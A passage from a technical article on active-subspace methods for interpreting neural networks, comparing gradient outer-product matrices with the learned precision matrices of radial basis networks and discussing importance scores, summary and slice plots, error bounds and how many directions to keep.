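| 17 bumps, random weights (average over draws) | 2.65 | 0.34 |

The random weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. They seldom cancel each other's slopes as the equal weights do, so x₁ comes first again. More generally, Wycoff and colleagues prove that if f is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with variance σ² and this Gaussian kernel, the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over draws is exactly σ²P. P is thus a good guess at C before one has seen the weights. But a trained network has one particular set of weights, fitted to the data and far from random.

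The positions of the centres can also give C a dominant direction that P lacks. Let P be the identity, so all its eigenvalues are equal, and place a bump of weight 1 at (1, 1) and one of weight −1 at (−1, −1). For standard normal inputs, the eigenvalues of C are 0.34 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.08 perpendicular to it. The diagonal therefore has 80% of the eigenvalue total in C, compared with 50% in P. D'Agostino and colleagues note that each bump is a product of one-dimensional factors along P's eigenvectors, and infer that the variation of f is also aligned with those eigenvectors. (Their printed product formula omits the squares on the distances.) Each bump is aligned with the eigenvectors, but a sum of bumps may not be.

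### What the penalties do to unused directions

A defender of the method can reply that training would never keep the row of equal bumps. A single bump with P = diag(0, 1) and weight 2.507 gives practically the same output, while reducing the sum of P's eigenvalues from 5 to 1 and the sum of squared weights from 17 to 6.3. Both penalties favour this simpler network, whose P has the correct top direction.

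*A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies predictors of the form f(Ux), where f is a kernel model with a smoothness penalty and training chooses U and f together. It assumes that the expected output depends only on the projection of the inputs onto some subspace. The paper proves that at every global minimum of the expected loss, U removes all directions orthogonal to that subspace, even though the loss has no penalty on U. If the smoothness penalty is weak enough, U removes nothing else. With finite data, the probability that U has the right rank approaches 1 as the sample grows.

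In one experiment, the output depended on two linear combinations of fifty inputs. With only 300 samples, U often had rank two or less over a wide range of penalty strengths. The low rank was exact, which is surprising because the optimisation was not explicitly designed to produce it.

The theorem assumes that the part of the input in the relevant subspace is independent of the rest, though an extension covers correlated Gaussian inputs. It also concerns global minima, and Adam may stop at a local one. Chen and colleagues' model uses a smoothness penalty, while the radial basis network uses a penalty on squared weights, which cross-validation can set to zero. So the theorem makes it plausible that a well-trained network will shrink directions it does not use, but does not guarantee this for a particular run.

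More importantly, the result applies only to unused directions, so it gives no reason to think that P ranks the used ones correctly. The penalty on U can make that ranking worse.

### Directions in which the model is nearly linear

Consider one input and two bumps, centred at 1 and −1. To make f(x) ≈ x between −1 and 1, we can use very wide bumps with large weights of opposite sign:

- With γ = 0.01 and weights of 50 and −50, f(1) = 0.990.
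- With γ = 0.005 and weights of 100 and −100, f(1) = 0.995.

Halving the eigenvalue of P changed the function by half a per cent and raised its mean squared slope from 0.98 to 0.99. If we kept halving γ and doubling the weights, P's eigenvalue would approach zero while the slope approached 1. Doing so lowers the penalty on U, and only the penalty on the weights counteracts this. When λ_w is zero, as in the best settings for those nine datasets, nothing in the loss stops the eigenvalue from shrinking, although the optimiser may stop first.

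A small eigenvalue of P can therefore mean either that the model's output does not depend on a direction or that it is nearly linear along it. If an input has a small effect that oscillates rapidly, the network needs narrow bumps along that input, so the input's eigenvalue will be large.

This is why the length scales of a Gaussian process ranked the inputs of 0.1 sin(20x₁) − 4x₂² wrongly in the earlier example. When P is diagonal, the square root of each diagonal entry is the inverse of an input's length scale. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) describes the same bias towards nonlinear inputs. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, tested it with a sum of eight sine curves, one per input, ranging from almost straight to strongly curved. They scaled the curves so that all eight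 inputs mattered equally, each contributing the same variance to the output. The inverse length scales, averaged over 200 datasets of 300 points with uniform inputs, still gave about half of the inputs a relevance close to zero.

*Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of this way of selecting inputs, recommends the mean squared slope along each input as a better measure of its effect on predictions. These are the diagonal entries of C, and they reduce the bias but don't remove it. In the experiment by Paananen and colleagues, the true function's mean squared slope is about 9.9 for the most curved input and 3.0 for the straightest when the inputs are uniform, and 10.7 and 6.2 when they are Gaussian. A wiggle has steep slopes even if the output stays within a narrow range, so C also gives it more weight than its share of the variance. But C does not reduce the slope of a straight line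 to zero, as P can.

Cai also warns that the data determine length scales only weakly. Two training runs can give nearly identical predictions but visibly different length scales, and the result may depend on the starting point because the likelihood can have several local maxima. The two near-linear networks above show how this happens. It is worth training a radial basis network from several starting points and comparing P and C across the runs. If P changes between runs but C stays stable, the runs have learned essentially the same function but represent it differently.

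### Computing C as well

Since C is so easy to compute for this network, there is little reason to report P alone. After training:

1. Calculate s(x) at each data point from the weights, centres and bump heights.
2. Average the outer products ssᵀ.
3. Multiply by P on both sides.

Automatic differentiation gives the same answer and is a good check on the formula.

Changing the input units changes P by the same rule as C. The inputs to this network need comparable scales before training, because the penalty on U depends on the units and a network trained in different units may learn a different function.

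When all but a few eigenvalues of P are negligible, the network usually uses at most those few directions, unless the weights are so large that small eigenvalues still produce sizeable slopes. C then measures how much the output changes along each direction. For a two-dimensional plot, the two matrices may give the same plane with its axes in a different order, or different planes if there are three or more useful directions.

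Some theory also favours C for finding the directions in the underlying data. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* analyses a kernel model whose metric stays fixed during training, so there is no learned P to inspect. Under its assumptions, the leading eigenvectors of the fitted model's C recover the relevant subspace, even when there is too little data for accurate predictions. Recursive feature machines build on the same idea by using the C of one fitted kernel model as the metric for the next.

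### Scoring the inputs

A direction that mixes many inputs can be hard to interpret, so D'Agostino and colleagues also assign a score to each input. They take the absolute value of every entry of P's eigenvectors, multiply each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, and add:

importance = Σ_k γ_k |v_k|.

The scores are then rescaled to lie between zero and one. For the ridge function sin(0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂), a perfect fit with one non-zero eigenvalue would give scores in the ratio 1 to 9, the same as the coefficients.

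The score fails when eigenvalues are equal or close together. If P is the identity in three dimensions, every direction is an eigenvector, and the software may return any three at right angles. The coordinate axes give scores of (1, 1, 1). The equally valid eigenvectors (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) give (1.41, 1.41, 1), which makes the third input appear less important even though all three inputs play the same role in P. The two-dimensional identity does not reveal this problem, because any rotation of the eigenvectors changes both scores by the same amount.

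Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but near-ties have the same effect. Adding an off-diagonal entry of 0.001 between the first two inputs forces the eigenvectors to be the mixed ones, so a change of 0.1% in one pair of entries moves the scores by 41%. This could easily happen with a dataset that has many inputs and a long tail of similar eigenvalues.

The diagonal of P avoids the problem because it does not depend on which eigenvectors the software returns. Its i-th entry is Σ_k γ_k v_ik², where v_ik is the i-th entry of v_k. In the example, the diagonal is (1, 1, 1) for either choice of eigenvectors. The square root of the i-th entry is the inverse of the bump's width along input i with the other inputs fixed. For the ridge function, these square roots are again in the ratio 1 to 9.

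The diagonal of P still has the bias against nearly linear inputs, so the square roots of the diagonal entries of C, which are root-mean-square slopes, are a better score. D'Agostino and colleagues used a similar measure as their standard for approximate true importance in a ship-hull design problem. They averaged the absolute slopes of the true function, estimated by finite differences at 84 points. Their score came closer to this standard than those of the four other methods they tried, and it correctly identified the five inputs that had no effect.

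Even with the true function in hand, "importance" is ambiguous. One of their synthetic problems uses the function

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

with all inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The fourth input accounts for the largest part of the function's variance, about 35%. By mean squared slope it is only fourth, with 100, behind 152 for each of x₁ and x₂ and 133 for x₃. With 500 and 1,000 training points, the radial basis network's scores differed from those of all the other methods. It would be hasty to call that an error without first deciding which kind of importance the score should measure.

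### Averaging second derivatives instead

Because P consists of second derivatives, it is natural to ask whether one could find directions by averaging the second derivatives of the model itself. Ker-Chau Li proposed this for regression data in 1992. His method, principal Hessian directions, takes the eigenvectors of E[∇²f] whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. For the radial basis network, the formula for ∇²f above gives

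E[∇²f] = P T P − E[f] P, where T = E[Σ_m w_m φ_m(x)(x − c_m)(x − c_m)ᵀ].

This third matrix does not, in general, equal P or C. Any direction that P removes has a zero eigenvalue in all three matrices.

Averaging second derivatives without squaring them lets positive and negative values cancel, which is the problem that led us to use outer products. For example, the second derivative of x³ is 6x, which averages to zero over any range symmetric about zero. The method also cannot find the one direction a linear function depends on, because the function's second derivatives are all zero.

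The method fails for relu networks if one computes the Hessians by automatic differentiation. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at its kinks, which a random input almost never hits. For relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), the computed average is a matrix of zeros however many inputs one samples, whereas C has eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4.

For standard normal inputs, Stein's lemma recovers the information at the kinks by replacing the average second derivative with E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)], which requires the network's outputs but not its derivatives. For the two relu units, this gives 0.40 along each input. The expectation is still zero for a linear function, so it can complement C but not replace it.

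## Drawing the model along one or two directions

The eigenvectors of C give the axes for a plot of the model. The analyst also has to choose how to treat the inactive variables, which affect the output unless their eigenvalues are exactly zero. A summary plot leaves them at their values in real inputs, a slice plot holds them fixed, and a third option is to average over them. These choices all give the same curve for a ridge function, but different results for most trained networks.

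### Summary plots

A summary plot is a scatter plot of the model's output at real inputs. The idea comes from regression statistics, and it takes little work once C is available:

1. Take a few hundred inputs, scaled in the same way as for C.
2. Compute the output f(xⱼ) at each.
3. Compute the active variable yⱼ = w₁ᵀxⱼ, where w₁ is the first eigenvector.
4. Plot f(xⱼ) against yⱼ. For two directions, put w₁ᵀxⱼ and w₂ᵀxⱼ on the axes and show the output by colour.

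The vertical axis should be the model's output, not the training target, because noise in the targets would thicken the scatter. A trained network is deterministic, so if two points have the same active variable y but different outputs, the inactive variables must account for the difference. The plot does not show which inactive variable is responsible. With two directions, the spread is harder to see because it appears only as neighbouring points of different colours.

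### Slice plots

A slice plot evaluates the model at new inputs that the analyst constructs:

1. Lay a grid over the range of the active variables.
2. Choose one value z₀ for the inactive variables.
3. Map each grid value y back to an input, x = W₁y + W₂z₀.
4. Undo the scaling if the network expects raw inputs, and compute f(x).
5. Draw a curve for one direction or a contour map for two.

The usual choice is z₀ = 0, which gives x = W₁y. If the inputs are centred, this slice passes through the mean input. If they are not, zero may be far from the data, and the better choice is z₀ = W₂ᵀx̄, where x̄ is the mean input. A slice through a particular input x₀ uses z₀ = W₂ᵀx₀.

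*Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models* (2016), which describes software for drawing slices of fitted models, notes that a slice represents the model exactly, without averaging. But a single slice doesn't show how different the next one would look.

### A clean line through a thick scatter

Take f = y + z², with y and z independent and uniform between −½ and ½. The gradient is (1, 2z), so the eigenvalues are 1 along y and 4E[z²] = 1/3 along z. The active variable is y. (It would lose first place if the standard deviation of z rose above ½. Here it is 0.29.)

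The slice at z = 0 is the straight line f = y, so a reader who saw only this slice would conclude that the model is linear. The summary plot is a band that extends from that line to 0.25 above it. Because z² is never negative, the slice runs along the bottom edge of the band and is lower than the model's output at practically every real input.

The table treats each curve as a prediction of f from y alone. The total variance of f is 0.0889.

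| Curve | Formula | Mean squared error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice at z = 0 | y | 0.0125 | 86% |
| Slice at z = ½ | y + 0.25 | 0.0333 | 62.5% |
| Average over z | y + 0.083 | 0.0056 | 94% |

### Averaging over the inactive variables

The curve in the last row is the conditional mean G(y) = E[f | y], the average output over all inputs that share the same active variables. No other function of y has a smaller mean squared error. Constantine and colleagues estimate it by drawing N random values of z for each grid value of y and averaging the N outputs, which multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + 1/N. In the example, one draw per grid value gives an error of 0.0111 and ten give 0.0061.

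Reported successes use a single evaluation, which for Gaussian inputs is at x = W₁y, the slice at z = 0. This is reasonable when the discarded eigenvalues are tiny. In the example, setting z = 0 does slightly worse than drawing z at random, because z² is smallest at zero.

The random values of z must come from the distribution of z given y. For real data, the easiest way to meet this requirement is to draw a smooth curve or a running mean through the summary plot. A partial dependence plot instead combines every grid value of y with every observed z, whether or not the two occur together. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn that this can average over implausible combinations when inputs are correlated, in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a survey of methods for explaining models that imitate simulators.

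Averaging can also remove an effect altogether. Let f = yz, where y and z are independent and symmetric about zero. If z has the larger variance, y is the active variable. The average over z is zero for every y, and so is the slice at z = 0. The summary plot is shaped like a bow tie, since the output rises with y when z is positive and falls when z is negative. Palar and colleagues recommend drawing individual curves alongside the average, one for each observed setting of the other variables. Here those curves would be straight lines with different slopes.

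### How much of the output the plot explains

A plot along one or two directions should come with the share of output variance that those directions explain:

share = Var(G(y)) / Var(f) = 1 − E[(f − G(y))²] / Var(f).

One can estimate it by fitting a smooth curve (or a surface, for two directions) to half of the points in the summary plot and measuring its squared error on the other half. Using the same points for both would understate the error of a curve that bends to follow individual points. If y and z are independent, one can avoid fitting a curve by evaluating the model at pairs of inputs with the same y and separately drawn z. The covariance between the two outputs then equals Var(G(y)).

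The first eigenvalue's share of the total does not determine how much variance its direction explains. In the example above, the share is 75% and the direction explains 94% of the variance. For the sum of two relu units with standard normal inputs, the share was also 75%, but the first direction explained only 85%. The discarded eigenvalues do give an upper bound on the unexplained variance. For z uniform on an interval of length 1, the bound is the discarded eigenvalue divided by π². In the example above, this bound is 38% of the total variance, while the actual unexplained variance is 6%.

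A one-direction plot can show visible scatter even when the first eigenvalue is a large share of the eigenvalue sum. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, studied a seven-input formula for a piston's cycle time, where that share is about 88%. Their one-direction plot of 500 random inputs has a clear trend, but they judged the spread around it too large for some uses and thought two directions might work better. By my calculation from their published coefficients, a straight line through the plot explains about 90% of the variance. The remaining 10% is vertical scatter with a standard deviation nearly a third of the output's.

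### Grid points far from any data

A slice may evaluate the network at inputs unlike any in its training data, whereas a summary plot uses real inputs. Suppose there are 30 independent standard normal inputs and we draw two directions. The other 28 coordinates of a typical data point form a vector of length about √28 ≈ 5.3, so the slice at z = 0 passes about five standard deviations away from nearly every point. Projecting the data onto the slice discards this distance, so the grid may still look well covered.

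When inputs are bounded, mapping an active variable back with z = 0 can give an input outside the bounds. For exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) on the square from −1 to 1, the active variable reaches 1.313 at the corner (1, 1), but that value maps back to (1.21, 0.52). Constantine and colleagues avoid this by searching for an input within the bounds that has the required active variables, so the inactive variables change from one grid point to the next.

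Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, measured how empty slices can be. In datasets of 2,000 rows and 15 numeric variables, they counted the observations close to each of 30 slices. Slices through randomly chosen observations averaged 8 and 16 neighbours in two real datasets, but only about one in simulated normal or uniform data, where the count included little besides the chosen observation itself. Placing the slices at cluster centres raised the averages for the real datasets to 23 and 34, because real data tend to be clumpy.

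Their method of drawing nearby data also works for active subspaces. Each observation gets the weight max(0, 1 − dᵢ/σ), where dᵢ is the distance from its inactive variables to z₀ and σ is a chosen cut-off. Points on the slice appear in full colour, more distant ones fade, and those beyond the cut-off disappear. If almost no points are visible at any reasonable σ, the slice shows how the network extrapolates. I would then rely on the summary plot, or draw several slices through real inputs. Using medoids (cluster centres that are themselves observations) guarantees at least one data point on each slice.

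### Plots from a radial basis network

D'Agostino and colleagues draw their radial basis networks along the leading eigenvectors of the precision matrix P, not C. They project the data onto the first two eigenvectors, then compute the function values by mapping these latent points back to input space with x = Vz. The columns of V are P's eigenvectors, and z here contains all the latent coordinates, active and inactive. With two inputs, the plot is a rotation of the original picture. Their Wine dataset has 13 inputs, and mapping back from two coordinates leaves the other eleven latent coordinates at zero, so the contour map shows a slice of the function.

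Only the first two eigenvalues of P were clearly different from zero for Wine, which suggests that other slices would look similar. But as the previous section showed, small eigenvalues of P can occur with sizeable slopes when the weights are large. Comparing the map with the network's outputs at the full, unprojected inputs would show whether other slices do differ. D'Agostino and colleagues rescale the function values in their plots to between zero and one, so the colours do not show how large the variation is in the output's original units.

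Their two sine examples have a single direction each, and they plot the fitted function along it, marking its values at the data points and at the centres of the bumps. For the target functions themselves, the directions and curves are:

- sin(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) has direction (0.707, 0.707) and becomes sin(0.707y).
- sin(0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂) has direction (0.110, 0.994) and becomes sin(0.906y).

Both plots are sine curves that differ only in how far they are stretched horizontally. The weights show which inputs matter, so the axis label should include them. Rotating to the active variable helps much more for the first function than for the second. With standard normal inputs, x₁ alone explains 48% of the first function's variance, while the active variable explains all of it. For the second function, x₂ alone explains 98.5%.

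### Reading the weights

The entries of an eigenvector are the weights of the scaled inputs in the active variable. Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli (2014), in *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model*, computed these weights for the maximum power of a solar cell as a function of five inputs, each scaled to run from −1 to 1. The last column gives the share of output variance due to each input alone (its first-order Sobol' index).

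| Input | Weight | Weight squared | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-circuit current | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Saturation current (logarithm) | −0.42 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Ideality factor | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Series resistance | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shunt resistance | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They considered the weights and the variance shares hard to compare because the two are normalised differently. Squaring the weights makes them easy to compare, since an eigenvector's squared entries add up to 1. For a linear function of independent inputs with equal variances, the squared weights equal the variance shares exactly. We would expect the close match here from a nearly linear function, but the two columns could disagree for a strongly curved one.

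The overall sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If w₁ is an eigenvector, so is −w₁, and switching between them reflects the plot left to right. Only the relative signs of the components are informative. For example, the components for the short-circuit current and the saturation current have opposite signs, so the two currents push the output in opposite directions, on the whole. Only the plot shows whether the output rises or falls with the active variable.

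To check that the weights were stable, Constantine and colleagues resampled their 1,000 gradients with replacement and recomputed the eigenvectors each time. They then plotted each of 100 outputs 20 times, once for each of 20 resampled pairs of eigenvectors, and the positions formed tight clusters. Anyone repeating this should first flip any resampled eigenvector whose dot product with the original is negative, or half of a cluster may appear on the wrong side of the plot.

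As with P, the axes can rotate between samples when eigenvalues of C are nearly equal. Constantine and Diaz give the example (x₁² + x₂²)/2 on the square from −1 to 1, for which both eigenvalues are 1/3. If the plot includes both directions, a rotation only turns the picture, so one should interpret the plane rather than its axes. If it includes only one, that direction and its weights are arbitrary. How many directions to keep therefore depends on the gaps between eigenvalues, which the next section covers.

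A stable direction may still combine inputs in a way that has no obvious name. Constantine and Diaz ask what a climate scientist could do with knowing that three times a cloud parameter plus two times a radiation parameter is important. They score the individual inputs by the diagonal entries of C, computed from the kept directions only. These scores rank the inputs but discard the signs of the weights and the combination itself. Another option is to set the small weights to zero, rescale the rest, and recompute the share of variance explained. If the share barely falls, as with the second sine function, the simpler direction can replace the original and may be easier to name.

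### Other ways to project the data

Many pictures of neural networks look like summary plots but have axes chosen for another purpose. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods that arrange data points, or a layer's activations, so that similar ones are close together. The Grand Tour animates a cloud of points, smoothly rotating it through different two-dimensional views. None of these methods uses the gradient of the output, so they don't rank directions by how strongly the output responds to them.

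*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) compares linear projections with t-SNE and UMAP on the ten class probabilities from a classifier of handwritten digits. The network learned to recognise the digit 1 at epoch 14 of training and the digit 7 at epoch 21. Both changes were easy to see in the linear projections but hard to find in the t-SNE and UMAP plots. t-SNE and UMAP position each point using the whole dataset, so a change in one class can move all the others. Their plots also kept changing after the network had largely settled, around epoch 30.

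Because an active-subspace plot is a linear projection, a new input's position, W₁ᵀx, does not depend on the other points, and the analyst can map a position back to an input after choosing the inactive variables. However, a function may need more directions than a page can show, and *Active Manifolds* (2019) raises this limitation in arguing for curved alternatives. With three or four active variables, a Grand Tour restricted to them would be a sensible compromise.

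Whether these plots explain a model depends on the definition of explainability. Palar and colleagues describe a weak notion that covers any after-the-fact analysis revealing part of the relationship between inputs and outputs, even approximately. Stronger notions require an explanation to be meaningful to people. They count active subspaces as an explanation method because the plots can show curvature, multiple peaks and the number of directions that matter. They also include principal component analysis and t-SNE when the aim is to understand the problem being modelled. An active-subspace plot meets the weak standard, and the share of variance explained measures how faithful it is. It meets a stronger standard only if someone who knows the inputs can also say what the weighted combination on the axis means.

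## Deciding how many directions the eigenvalues support

A plot can show one or two active variables, so the analyst has to decide whether one is enough, two are enough, or the model needs more. The eigenvalues of C help because the ones left out set an upper limit on the gap between the model's output and the plotted curve. The actual error may be smaller than this limit, and the usual rules for reading the eigenvalues can disagree. The eigenvalues are also only estimates from a finite number of gradients.

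### The error bound

The conditional mean G(y) is the best prediction of the output from the n active variables. Constantine and colleagues prove that its mean squared error is at most a constant times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues:

E[(f − G(y))²] ≤ K(λₙ₊₁ + … + λ_m).

The proof has three steps:

1. Hold y fixed. The output then depends only on the inactive variables z, and G(y) is its average, so the mean squared error at this y is the variance of the output over z.
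2. Apply the Poincaré inequality: the variance of a function is at most K times the mean squared length of its gradient. In other words, a function cannot vary much without sloping somewhere.
3. Average over y. The entries of the gradient with respect to z are the slopes along the discarded eigenvectors, and the mean squares of those slopes are the discarded eigenvalues.

The Poincaré constant K depends on the distribution of the inputs but not on f. For independent standard normal inputs it is 1. For normal inputs with standard deviation σ it is σ², and for one input uniform on an interval of length ℓ it is ℓ²/π². Step 2 needs a K that works for the distribution of z at every value of y. Standard normal inputs cause no trouble here, because z is standard normal whatever y is. For m inputs uniform between −1 and 1, K = 4m/π² is large enough, which is about 4 for ten inputs. (Constantine and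 colleagues give 2√m/π. That figure applies to root mean squares, so it has to be squared here.)

K can be very large when the inputs form separate clusters. Suppose half the values of one input come from a normal distribution centred at −3 and half from one centred at 3, both with standard deviation 0.5. Let f equal −1 to the left of −1, equal 1 to the right of 1, and rise linearly in between. The variance of f is almost 1, but hardly any inputs fall on the slope, so the mean squared slope is only about 0.00003 and K must exceed 30,000. The inputs to a classifier may well be clustered like this, and the bound is then of little use. A finite set of data points has no Poincaré constant, because a function can have zero gradient at every point and still take different values at different points. When the analyst averages over data points, the bound applies only to a smooth distribution that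 the points represent.

### How loose the bound is

For relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) with standard normal inputs, the eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. Keeping one direction discards the eigenvalue 1/4, and K is 1, so the mean squared error is at most 0.25. The total variance of the output is about 0.68, so one direction must explain at least 63% of it. It actually explains 85%, with a mean squared error of about 0.10.

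The function y² + z/2 has eigenvalues of 4 and 1/4, so discarding z gives the same bound of 0.25. This time the error is exactly 0.25, because the output is linear in z. Two functions with the same discarded eigenvalue can therefore have quite different errors. The eigenvalues also give no matching lower bound on the error, because a large discarded eigenvalue may come from a ripple too small to matter.

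Constantine and colleagues call the Poincaré bound "notoriously loose" and replace K with a smaller number to estimate the error. The smallest value they consider is the ratio of the output's variance to the sum of the eigenvalues. For the two relu units this ratio is 0.68, giving an estimated error of 0.17, which is closer than the bound to the true error of 0.10. For y² + z/2 the ratio is 0.53 and the estimate is 0.13, about half the true error. The estimate is a reasonable rough guide, but it does not bound the error.

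### When the directions are slightly wrong

The bound assumes exact eigenvectors. In practice the analyst has estimates, and an estimated active subspace is tilted slightly away from the true one. Some of the steep slope then falls in the directions that the plot ignores. If ε measures the size of the tilt, the bound becomes

K(ε√(λ₁ + … + λₙ) + √(λₙ₊₁ + … + λ_m))².

Constantine and colleagues define ε from the difference between the full sets of true and estimated eigenvectors. Their proof depends only on the distance between the two active subspaces, which is the sine of the largest angle between them. Rotating the axes within the active subspace doesn't change this distance, so it doesn't affect the proof.

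For the two relu units, a tilt of 0.1 (about 6 degrees) raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.34. The proportional increase is much larger when the eigenvalues fall steeply. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.000001, the bound is 0.000001 for exact directions and 0.01 with the same tilt. A very small second eigenvalue therefore guarantees a very small error only if the first direction is equally accurate.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

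The bound does not tell us where to cut. Suppose a model has six standard normal inputs and its gradient matrix has eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.5, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0002. Common rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Directions kept |
|---|---|
| Largest difference between neighbours (visible on a linear axis) | 1 |
| At least 95% of the sum | 2 |
| Largest ratio between neighbours (visible on a logarithmic axis) | 3 |
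| Root-mean-square slope above 0.1 | 3 |
| Root-mean-square slope above 0.01 | 6 |

On a linear axis, the first eigenvalue looks much larger than the rest, and the last four or five look like zero. On a logarithmic axis, the first three are close together, and the largest drop, by a factor of 500, comes after the third. The bound on the mean squared error is 1.50 with one direction, 0.50 with two and 0.0017 with three, so here the logarithmic axis shows where the bound becomes small. The linear axis better shows the total slope that each cut leaves out.

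A linear axis can also suggest a cut-off where there is none. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, the plot seems to drop sharply after the first and then run flat. On a logarithmic axis, the same eigenvalues form a straight line with no gap.

Logarithmic axes magnify rounding error. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, so errors in Ĉ are around 10⁻⁷ of its largest eigenvalue. Computed eigenvalues below this floor are mostly noise and may be negative. Taking the singular values of the stacked gradients instead lowers the floor to about 10⁻¹⁴. The eigenvalues are worth plotting on both linear and logarithmic axes, with the floor marked.

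### The largest gap

Constantine and Gleich recommend cutting at the largest spectral gap, because a subspace on the edge of a large gap is easier to estimate. If the error in Ĉ is a fraction ε of the largest eigenvalue, and ε is small enough, the distance between the true and estimated subspaces is at most

4λ₁ε / (λₙ − λₙ₊₁).

With the six eigenvalues above and an error of 0.5%, this gives 0.02 for one direction but 0.40 for either two or three. By this measure, the one-dimensional subspace is by far the safest choice.

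However, the formula overestimates the error for three directions, because it allows the sampling error to point anywhere, whereas the gradients of this model have almost no component outside the first three eigenvectors. If we assume for simplicity that the slopes along the six eigenvectors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the typical error in the subspace with 100 gradients is about 2 degrees for one direction, 8 degrees for two and 0.4 degrees for three. The differences after the second and third eigenvalues are nearly equal (0.5 and 0.499), but the ratios are 2 and 500. The error therefore depends on the ratio as well as the difference, which is another reason to look at a logarithmic plot.

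Constantine and Gleich's own tests support the same conclusion. For one of their quadratic functions, the eigenvalues decayed exponentially, with an extra drop after the third. Constantine and Gleich estimated this function's three-dimensional subspace more accurately than its one- or two-dimensional ones. Because the decay was exponential, the drop after the third eigenvalue was probably larger than the earlier drops only as a ratio.

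The size of the gap needed depends on how the projection will be used. In their solar-cell study, Constantine and colleagues note that approximating a function everywhere may require a much larger gap than approximating its average or its bounds. If there is no gap within the number of directions one can use in practice, Constantine and Gleich suggest looking for another kind of structure. For a plot, the first three eigenvalues are the ones to check. If the first two are similar and the third is much smaller, a two-dimensional plot is a natural choice.

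### A share of the total

Principal component analysis often keeps enough components to account for a fixed share of the eigenvalue sum, such as 95%. The solar-cell study calls such rules "not well-justified" for active subspaces, since the aim is to find the directions in which the function changes most, not to capture the variance of its gradient. That seems too strong, because the sum of the discarded eigenvalues appears in the error bound. The main problem with these rules is that a given share does not correspond to a particular error.

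Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, used a 95% rule on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and treated the values in a hidden layer as the inputs to the rest of the network. They then counted the directions needed in each layer:

| Layer | Neurons | Directions counted |
|---|---|---|
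| 4 | 8,192 | 105 |
| 5 | 16,384 | 84 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 54 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 36 |

Each of what Cui and colleagues call "active neurons" is a weighted combination of all the neurons in the layer. The counts are based on gradients of the loss rather than of a logit, so images that the network already classified confidently and correctly contributed little.

The paper defines the threshold as 95% of the eigenvalue sum, but the formula it uses in practice takes the square root of both sums before dividing, so reaching 95% requires only about 90% of the sum. The paper's other results confirm this. At layer 7, 50 directions still left out 6% of the sum, so 36 directions could not have held 95%.

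They also tested the cut directly by replacing everything after a chosen layer with a projection onto a few directions, followed by a quadratic polynomial. The original network was 93.28% accurate. The table gives the loss of accuracy before any retraining.

| Cut after layer | Directions kept | Share of eigenvalue sum left out | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 34% | 7.06 |
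| 5 | 50 | 18% | 4.40 |
| 5 | 75 | 11% | 3.64 |
| 7 | 25 | 15% | 0.79 |
| 7 | 50 | 6% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 75 | 3% | 0.77 |

At layer 7, going from 25 to 75 directions barely changed accuracy, although the share left out fell from 15% to 3%. The remaining loss there probably came from the polynomial. At layer 5, leaving out a similar share (18%) lowered accuracy by over four points. A 95% threshold therefore doesn't reliably predict accuracy. The eigenvalues also had no natural cutoff, because the singular values at these layers fell almost exponentially.

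Reducing thousands of neurons to dozens worked less well for ResNet-110, a 110-layer residual network whose eigenvalues fell more slowly. With 50 directions, its accuracy dropped from 93.78% to about 90% even after retraining. Cui and colleagues suggest that this happens because each residual layer adds its input to its output, so the layer's matrix of derivatives is the identity plus a correction and is unlikely to have low rank.

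### An absolute threshold

Parkinson and colleagues define the effective index rank as the number of directions whose root-mean-square slope is above a chosen threshold ε. These slopes are the square roots of C's eigenvalues, so ε has an understandable unit, output per unit of input. For example, if a regression network predicts house prices from standardised inputs, an analyst might ignore any direction with a root-mean-square slope below £100 per standard deviation.

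Unlike a share, this count does not fall when the model also has one very steep direction. Multiplying the output by ten does change the count, unless the analyst also multiplies the threshold by ten. Thresholds are therefore awkward to compare between logits, which have no natural unit. The count also leaves out directions below the threshold, even when their eigenvalues add up to a large total. A hundred directions with slopes of 0.09 would all fall below a threshold of 0.1, but their eigenvalues would sum to 0.81. Analysts should therefore report the sum of the discarded eigenvalues along with the count.

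### Held-out error for each number of directions

The most direct way to choose n is to fit a curve or surface for each n and measure its held-out error, as in the previous section. This takes more work than looking at the eigenvalues, but it measures the error instead of only bounding it.

In *Active-subspace learning reveals dominant parameter directions in nuclear observables*, Plies, Companys Franzke and Schwenk (2026) studied how the calculated ground-state energy of oxygen-16 depends on 17 constants that set the forces between nucleons. They had 399 computed energies but no derivatives, so they estimated each gradient by fitting a linear function to neighbouring points. The first eigenvalue made up 99.8% of the sum of all the eigenvalues, and each of the others was at least a thousand times smaller than the first.

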